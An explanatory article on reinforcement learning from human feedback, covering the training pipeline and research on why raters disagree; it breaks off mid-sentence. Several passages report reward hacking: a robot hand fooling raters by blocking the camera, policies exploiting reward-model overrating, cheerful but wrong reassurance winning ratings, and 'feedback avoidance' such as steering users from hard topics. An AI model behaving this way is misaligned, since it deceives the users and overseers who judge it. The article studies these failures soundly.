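# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: rater disagreement, imitation without quality, and avoidance of feedback

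## How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. Somebody has to write the rule that calculates the reward. This is easy for a game with a score, but nobody has a satisfactory rule for "a helpful answer" or "a good summary". In RLHF, developers instead ask people to judge sample outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward.

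Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularized the method by applying it to Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify with a hand-written reward rule. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only learned to reproduce human summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the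 method to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters, the people who compare or score responses, preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By 2023, RLHF had become the central method for fine-tuning leading language models, as Casper, Davies and colleagues noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

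### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks: "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I eat it if I reheat it?" Response A is: "No, throw it away. Bacteria in rice can survive cooking as spores, and the toxin they make at room temperature can survive reheating too." Response B is: "Yes, that's usually fine! Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through, which kills any bacteria, and enjoy it within a day." A is the better answer, but B is friendlier and is what the user hoped to hear.

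Training starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of documents. Such a model might continue the rice question with an answer, or with three more questions in the style of a web forum. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, people write example responses and developers train the model to make those responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The result is the starting policy. A policy is the model in training, viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. This policy can answer the rice question, but it may well produce either A or B. One reason, Stiennon and colleagues explain, is that this kind of training does not distinguish between an invented fact and a slightly odd synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate all of the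 examples, including the bad ones.

Developers then sample several responses to the same prompt and ask a rater which ones are better. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These judgments are only relative, so the chosen answer may simply be less wrong than the other one, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some interfaces let raters mark how strong their preference is, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain "A" or "B" before training.

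The third step turns these choices into scores. Developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. This is the reward model. To connect numbers with choices they usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

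Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would change nothing. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a one-point lead, and 88% with a two-point lead. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

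Developers then adjust the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater passed over:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The reward model's loss is higher when it gave a lower probability to the rater's actual choice. If A scores one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, training pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

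In the last step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. The reward model has taken the rater's place. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

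The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which measures how far the probabilities of the policy $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the supervised model it started from. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, so a response that has become a hundred times more likely receives a penalty of $4.6\beta$. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a handful of responses and keeps it near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. It may help less than hoped. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it had the same effect as stopping training earlier on the score from a "gold" reward model, which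 stood in for true quality, although this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution, which shows how much $\beta$ matters. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose A scores one point above B and the starting model was equally likely to write either. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy picks A over B 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts will prefer A. With $\beta = 0.5$, it picks A 88% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it picks B less than once for every 20,000 times it picks A. A small $\beta$ therefore turns a modest majority among raters into a near-certainty in the policy, whichever response the majority preferred.

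Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this equation to derive direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. Standard DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption and the raters' verdicts, so it inherits any flaws in either.

### True quality, the rater's verdict and the predicted score

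The $r$ in the formulas above is a predicted score, the reward model's estimate of a rater's verdict. Both the score and the verdict can differ from the response's true quality, which is how well it serves the person who asked, given everything relevant. The rater's verdict is what one particular person selects with limited time and knowledge. The predicted score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that training maximises in place of the quality that people want. In the rice example, A has the higher quality, but a rater who is in a hurry and knows nothing about food poisoning may still choose B. A reward model trained on many such choices may then give high scores to cheerful step-by-step reassurance in general, including in cases where any rater would have objected.

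Early experiments showed that human raters could approve of poor results. In one robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, people judged flat images of a robotic hand meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen this looked the same as reaching it. Stiennon and colleagues recount a milder case from an earlier summarisation project, in which labellers rated the summaries highly but the researchers thought them fairly poor. In response, they gave the labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good evidence that careful management brings ratings closer to quality, at least for short summaries, where the researchers could decide what "good" meant. It is harder to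 judge chatbot responses, because raters may not know what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and could only infer the user's intent. Those raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the paper calls quite high, but more than a quarter of paired verdicts still conflicted.

The reward model's scores also differ from human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the unfamiliar raters' choices, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. This small gap is evidence that the models had not merely memorised the preferences of a few contractors. But a reward model can be accurate on average and still be consistently biased. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries.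 When the improvements also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it tends to find whatever the reward model overrates. If this optimisation goes far enough, the score keeps rising while quality falls.

### Where things go wrong

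Casper and colleagues' survey groups RLHF's problems along the same lines: those with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, plus those that come from training the reward model and policy together. They also separate tractable problems, which better practice could address, from fundamental ones, whose solution would no longer count as RLHF, though they admit the boundary between the two is not sharp. They class raters' simple mistakes from fatigue or haste as tractable. The problems they class as fundamental include people's susceptibility to being misled into approving a bad answer and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

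In one of their examples, a rater compares two options. The first is always worth 1 to the rater. The rater recognises the second as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its value and counts it as 0 in the other 60%. The first option therefore wins most comparisons, even though the second is worth at least 4 on average. Collecting more honest "A or B" answers can't reveal this, because they don't record how much better the preferred option was.

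Rater disagreement arises when raters compare responses, and it becomes built into the system when developers fit a single score to their conflicting judgments. Imitation without quality can arise first in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to produce text that resembles good answers, whether or not the model has the knowledge behind them. The comparisons can then reward that resemblance again if raters judge by appearance.

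Feedback avoidance, behaviour that makes a rating or correction less likely to arrive or to take effect, arises in the reinforcement learning step. InstructGPT's training gave the policy little opportunity for it, because each episode ended after the policy wrote one response and the reward model scored it. A system that acts over many steps, or that talks with the people who will judge it, has more influence over what gets judged. Casper and colleagues suggest that a question-answering model trained with RLHF would have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics.

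### Human feedback in current training

Developers now mix human ratings with several other sources of reward. The most direct substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons instead of a person. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the motive as scale, since human labelling is a bottleneck. In constitutional AI, a prominent version of this method, the judging model works from a written list of principles. Anthropic says the later training of its model Claude Opus 4.7 aimed to produce an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text the model was trained on. Preference data of some kind is therefore still used at the frontier, though the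 phrase does not specify whether people or models expressed the preferences.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code, and use the result as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert notes that the same checks can also produce comparisons automatically, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. No such program exists for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as advice about leftover rice.

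Rubrics are meant for such cases. A rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt. Usually, a language model decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, a set-up that *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) applies to feedback on essays. A rubric for the rice question might give three points for advising against eating it, two for explaining that reheating does not solve the problem, and one for brevity. Response A earns all six points, while B earns only the point for brevity, however pleasant it is to read. The result depends on who wrote the list and on whether the judging model applies it correctly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the verifier's quality as the drawback of extending rewards beyond checkable tasks.

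Rubrics also don't necessarily replace comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them, rewarding both for agreement with a set of pairwise preferences. If those preferences favour B, training will produce rubrics that favour it too.

According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports, including DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's from 2026, suggest that rubrics, model-written judgements and programmed checks all have a practical role in large-scale training. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Companies still buy human comparisons. He says a typical contract provides weekly batches for six weeks, and a smaller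 one costs about half a million dollars. Much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and posing very hard tasks. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

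## Why raters disagree about an appropriate response

Developers who publish comparison data often release only the combined verdict on each pair of responses, so outsiders can't see whether the raters agreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual ratings behind two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They sorted examples of disagreement by cause and concluded that differences in what people want from a response explained most of the disagreement, and rater error much less.

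### How often raters disagree

MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters per pair. Each rater picked the better response or called a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters per pair. Its raters scored each response separately for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from these scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one.

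A pair counted as "diverging" if its raters favoured different responses, unless all of the preferences were slight. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. At least two raters significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's raters therefore disagreed less often, but a larger share of their disagreements were strong, although the two datasets measured strength of preference differently.

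Raters would sometimes agree even if they chose at random. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues used a version that weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives verdict $i$ while another gives verdict $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if their verdicts were unrelated. MultiPref's verdicts form a five-step scale, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". A disagreement between the two ends counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one step. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the weighted disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters includes agreement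 by chance. Two people choosing at random between two equally popular options would agree half the time, and correcting for that gives an unweighted kappa of roughly 0.45.

The first published version of HelpSteer2 omitted examples with high disagreement, so anyone who trains on it sees more agreement among raters than there was.

### The causes, with examples

Zhang and colleagues drew up their list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each. They agreed only moderately about the causes (an unweighted kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2), so small differences between the percentages below mean little. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

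| Cause | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse | 20% | 0% |
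| Errors | 14% | 24% |

An unclear request leaves each rater to decide what the user meant. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a widely used database program. One response was a speech in which the server introduced itself and described its strengths. The other was a command prompt awaiting input, as the real program would display. A rater who thinks the user wants to practise database commands will prefer the command prompt, while one who thinks the request is playful may prefer the speech.

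Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one response covered the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ over how much detail they want.

Raters also disagree about layout when the content is similar. Two responses explained how the hot pots of Chongqing and Chengdu differ. One covered spiciness, broth and dipping sauces in a numbered list, and the other gave each city its own heading. The list makes it easier to compare the two dishes point by point, while the headings help a reader who wants to read about only one of them.

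How technical a rater thinks a response should be depends on how much they think the user knows. For example, one user asked for an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat", a term they had overheard. One response presented the thought experiment as an objection to the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other said it illustrates the seemingly absurd consequences of quantum mechanics. The user's wording suggests they are a beginner, but some raters may feel that a beginner deserves the fuller explanation.

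Raters may be able to judge creative writing only by taste. One prompt was a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses were nonsense verse about beans, and a rater can only say which one was more fun.

Raters can disagree when one response refuses a request and the other complies. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response said that physical discipline is not acceptable and the other listed some methods. For a garbled sum beginning "Three x 9 minus s3v3n", one response said that it could not evaluate the expression and the other offered an interpretation. When another user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response refused and the other called the question fascinating. Raters can also disagree when neither response goes along with the user. When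 a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response said that Latinos, like anyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the other apologised and said the assumption was wrong. Pairs of this second kind made up a fifth of the diverging sample from MultiPref and none of HelpSteer2's. How often refusals cause disagreement presumably depends heavily on which prompts a dataset contains.

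Raters disagree when one notices a mistake that another misses, or when they differ over how much it matters. One prompt was a request for an algorithm that finds a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo $n$, a number whose powers run through the whole group. A response named the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers, not generators. Raters who know some number theory will mark this response down, but others will see a fluent explanation. The question about leftover rice could divide raters in the same way.

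Zhang and colleagues say that factors such as technical level, length and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence that many disagreements have a sensible explanation, but weaker evidence that these factors caused them. Two long answers nearly always differ in length or layout, even when all the raters agree, so finding such a difference in a disputed pair does not prove that it caused the dispute. Carelessness is harder to detect with this method because the two responses don't show whether a rater rushed or misread something. Some of the 39% and the 24% is probably noise, including choices the same rater would have made differently on another day.

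### Background and values

To learn whether disagreement is related to raters' backgrounds, researchers need many ratings of the same text and information about who gave them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected both for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 raters in the United States from several age and ethnic groups, each of whom judged all 350 conversations. After dropping 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, they had 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the typical three to five. A companion set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

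Raters of the smaller set answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" was enough to count the conversation as unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and the majority of raters disagreed with the expert on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. This may be partly because the experts knew the rules better, since they belonged to the team that writes the rater guidelines.

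The evidence on demographic groups is less clear. Latine raters agreed with one another more than other groups did by one measure, but by two others, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. None of these measures shows that one group held views opposed to another's. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics matter more than others for judgements of safety, and acknowledge that separating sincere differences from rater error needs more work.

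In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let people rate answers to their own questions. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants could talk about anything, about something important to their values, or about a subject their community disagrees on. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately did not define a good answer.

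Participants largely agreed on the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89, with a standard deviation of about 15. They disagreed more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. People rated answers differently even when they had asked the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

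This finding is hard to explain by raters misjudging what the user wants. PRISM's participants, unlike InstructGPT's raters, had written the prompts themselves, so they did not have to guess, and they still disagreed.

Kirk and colleagues also compared how groups ranked the models. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when they counted only participants in the United States, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Mistral rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied considerably. In the sample chosen to represent the US population, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning against three others. Random choice would give 25%, so people did share some preferences, but more than half the time they preferred another model. The models are now several generations old, so the specific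 rankings are of historical interest only, but the range of opinion among the participants is less likely to have changed.

Who rates the models affects which one comes out ahead. When Kirk and colleagues simulated panels made up only of men, or only of White people, the model that the panel chose tended to suit everyone else less well. Recruiting a more varied panel helps only if the comparisons can reveal how the raters differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents experiments in which the standard way of collecting preferences made some of them impossible to learn. The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset to help developers represent a wider range of preferences. They regard representation as an intermediate step, after which developers still have to decide which differences to accommodate.

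### Experts disagree too

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance, experts should agree more. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, then independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

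The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The value for all ratings together was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the answers and the rest from the raters and measurement error. The psychiatrists diverged most on answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, with scores an average of 0.60 points from the mean. They diverged least on ADHD, at 0.46 points.

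The raters agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly an answer states its limitations. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Of the 170 answers that Expert A scored 4, Expert C scored 163 as 2. Interviews showed that they disagreed because Expert C gave high marks only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

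The interviews also revealed broader differences. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user and was lenient towards safe but unhelpful answers. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help and worried that a cold, generic answer would make them close the chat. Expert C emphasised culture, since an answer that works in one community might be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues describe these as coherent professional frameworks and argue that further discussion could not have reconciled them.

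Three raters are too few to show how common such frameworks are among psychiatrists. Each expert scored each answer only once, so the study also can't show how much their own scores would have changed on a second reading. The intraclass correlation may exaggerate the disagreement, because it falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close. But these limitations don't account for the pattern in the boundaries scores, where Expert C applied a strict standard almost without exception and could say what it was.

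### Appropriateness depends on context

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, offer a general explanation for why sensible people disagree. They define appropriateness as whatever guides people by prescribing or ruling out particular speech, dress or behaviour, and argue that it varies with situation, role and culture. People speak more quietly indoors, for example, and a difficult topic may have to wait if the other person is frightened or in pain. Because roles differ, someone may joke about their own father but take offence when a friend joins in too eagerly. The statement "men should protect women" is chivalrous in some communities and discriminatory in others, and even in the latter a writing assistant could give the line to a medieval knight.

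In their account, people make these judgements in much the same way as a language model works. A person takes in the situation, their own identity and their memories of similar occasions, and the brain completes the pattern with something that fits, usually without deliberation. Between strangers, the memories come largely from norms, which Leibo and colleagues define as patterns of behaviour that a community customarily rewards with approval or discourages with disapproval. Norms can be arbitrary and can change quickly, as the norm on smoking in public did.

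The theory suggests that two careful raters can disagree because they fill in the missing context differently or because they learned different norms. Jafari and colleagues' Expert B described the first possibility, saying of the user, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Raters who imagine different users would also disagree about the Schrödinger's cat answers and the imitation database. The disagreements over refusals look more like a difference in norms.

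The theory conflicts with a common hope in AI research that people would agree if they knew more and thought for longer. Leibo and colleagues see the clearest form of this hope in "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a wish that humanity would supposedly share if everyone were wiser and better informed. They reply that some disagreements about values are fundamental, and that societies hold together because they have ways of managing conflict, such as courts, legislatures and manners. They conclude that a single standard for all AI systems would produce a bland model that pleases nobody. In their example, a tech support app and a comedy-writing app on the same phone both run on the same model. Its abilities are identical in both, but the user's choice of app indicates which jokes are acceptable.

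The theory fits the evidence on unclear requests, technical level and refusals well. It explains disagreement about errors less well, because the toxin in the rice makes people ill regardless of their community's norms. It may also fail to explain why a rater prefers one nonsense poem to another, since the theory is about shared norms and that preference may be purely personal. Leibo and colleagues did not test the theory on raters. A test could describe the user and the setting to only some raters. If missing context is a main cause of disagreement, those raters should agree with each other more than the rest do.

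People may also find several responses appropriate, and forcing them to choose one makes them look more divided than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, rather than which was best. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if it refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it refers to the formation of Malaysia. Three people judged each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses were each acceptable to a majority.

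Chua and colleagues call this a hidden consensus, which overstates it. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have passed the same test. The result therefore shows that participants were willing to accept more than one response, approving almost two of the three on average, but not that they agreed on which ones were acceptable. Two people who both find A and B acceptable may still choose differently when they must pick one, and their comparison will count as a disagreement.

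### How far guidelines help

Clearer instructions could address many of the causes of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. A developer can tell raters to choose the shorter of two complete answers, specify when to use headings, or describe the intended reader. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often adopt fixed policies, such as refusing a request if any users think the model should, or asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Instructions help less with differences in taste, and raters need knowledge or time to catch errors. For example, telling raters that dangerous advice always loses won't help one who believes that reheated rice is safe.

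The strongest evidence for guidelines comes from Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, but their labellers had close supervision as well as written instructions, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed. Summaries can also be checked against a source text. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had detailed descriptions of every score, as well as practice and discussion, and still agreed poorly. A rubric and a training session are therefore not always enough, although they may have helped, since the study had no untrained group for comparison.

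The boundaries scores are a good test of the two views. Jafari and colleagues argue that settling the dispute would have required one expert to abandon a clinical philosophy, and that longer training might only have measured the experts' willingness to conform. But one more line in the rubric, saying whether an answer must state that it comes from an AI, would probably have brought Expert A's and Expert C's scores much closer. Both experts could have followed that rule and still disagreed about whether it was good.

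Leibo and colleagues compare raters who work this way to a jury. Jurors apply the law as the judge explains it, whether or not they would have voted for it. Likewise, a developer can tell raters to apply a rubric and set aside their own preferences, so that their ratings express the developer's idea of a good response. This is fine if the developer has chosen the standard openly and for good reasons. But high agreement among such raters is evidence that the rubric is clear, and provides little evidence about whether users would have chosen the same standard.

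A rubric also cannot include every norm that raters apply. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which people recognise case by case but cannot put into precise words, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. They think implicit norms guide much more of human behaviour. If they are right, raters will still need their own judgement for qualities such as warmth and tact, however long the instructions are.

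Guidelines are therefore most useful where a developer can reasonably choose one policy for everybody, or where raters didn't know what to judge. A rule in favour of short answers might well have made MultiPref's raters agree about the necklace question, but the people who ask such questions would still differ over whether they wanted 53 words or 356.

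## Ratings that do not express a settled preference

Comparing raters assumes that each has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often do not, especially on questions of values, and that developers should check this before deciding how to combine ratings. In one of their examples, a person rated the same exchange three times on a scale up to 100 and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the model had replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Whichever score goes into the training data carries little information about what that person wants from a chatbot.

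### Unstable opinions and constructed preferences

Part of the argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side twice, when random answers would have produced 50%. Gradual changes of opinion do not explain this, because people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, the answers almost perfectly fitted a population of two groups, one with a fixed opinion and one answering at random. If a typical question divided people in the same way, about 30% would have a fixed opinion, since 30% plus half of the other 70% makes 65%. Such random answers are called non-attitudes.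 People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Psychologists also found that people who do weigh their options can reach a different answer when the question takes another form. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the first bet put a higher price on the second.

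Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. The reversals persisted when sceptical economists repeated the experiment with higher stakes and stricter controls, and disappeared only in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. This matters for ratings because raters choose between two responses for some datasets and score each response for others. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 differ in this way, so their formats may account for some of the difference in how often their raters disagreed.

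### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories by how much they reveal about the rater's values. A non-attitude is a rating from someone with no real preference about the content, such as the scores for "Hello". One rater gave scores of 89 and 15, on separate occasions, to the same accurate explanation of the rules on burying a geocache, a container hidden for treasure hunters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding such ratings or giving them less weight.

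A constructed preference is one the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model declined to take a side. The same person rated this reply twice, giving it 87 and 54. A rater could reasonably see the reply as balanced or as evasive. Either score reflects something the rater cares about, but it may not predict the next one.

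A measurement artefact comes from the rating process, for example when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the response. One model repeated the user's message word for word, and a rater scored this 47 one time and 1 another. A score of 1 is sensible for a broken reply, but the rater probably gave the 47 without reading it. The remedy is to improve the task or screen the raters.

A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes. It stays much the same when the rater sees the item again or reworded, fits their other opinions and predicts what they do. A rater who marks down reassuring answers about leftover rice every time, however the model phrases them, has a genuine preference for caution. A genuine preference can still be unsettled. One person gave the same reply, which agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scores of 63 and 85. Ghafouri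 and colleagues attribute the difference to real but unsettled views.

These categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, because an inconsistent pair of scores doesn't show what caused it. Ghafouri and colleagues decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They treat the close match between content and category as support for their scheme, but it follows largely from that decision. Comparison with other answers could also explain the greeting scores. The ratings come from the PRISM dataset, whose participants rated up to four answers to the same opening message, so a plain greeting could look poor beside a warmer one and excellent beside a broken one.

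### Consistent raters with different readings

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. Suppose a user writes that they have just failed their driving test for the third time. Response A lists common mistakes and explains how to book another test. Response B sympathises and says that plenty of good drivers needed several attempts. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks A, while one who takes it to mean emotionally supportive picks B. Each will make the same choice every time they see the pair, so repeating the comparison won't resolve their disagreement.

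Repeating the question can't detect whether raters interpret the criteria differently, because it compares each rater only with themselves. A rater who applies the same interpretation every time will look reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or using differential item functioning, a statistical method that looks for questions that groups answer differently even when their members are alike in the quality being measured. Interviews with the three psychiatrists showed that their scores for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" reflected different interpretations of that criterion.

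Ghafouri and colleagues think the remedy for rater disagreement depends on its cause. If raters have different values, a developer might personalise the model, but if they read the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question. The two causes can be hard to separate, since someone may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they value support.

### Asking the same rater again

The simplest test of consistency is to show a rater the same item again, preferably in another session. For rater $a$, the result is the share of repeated items that received nearly the same rating both times:

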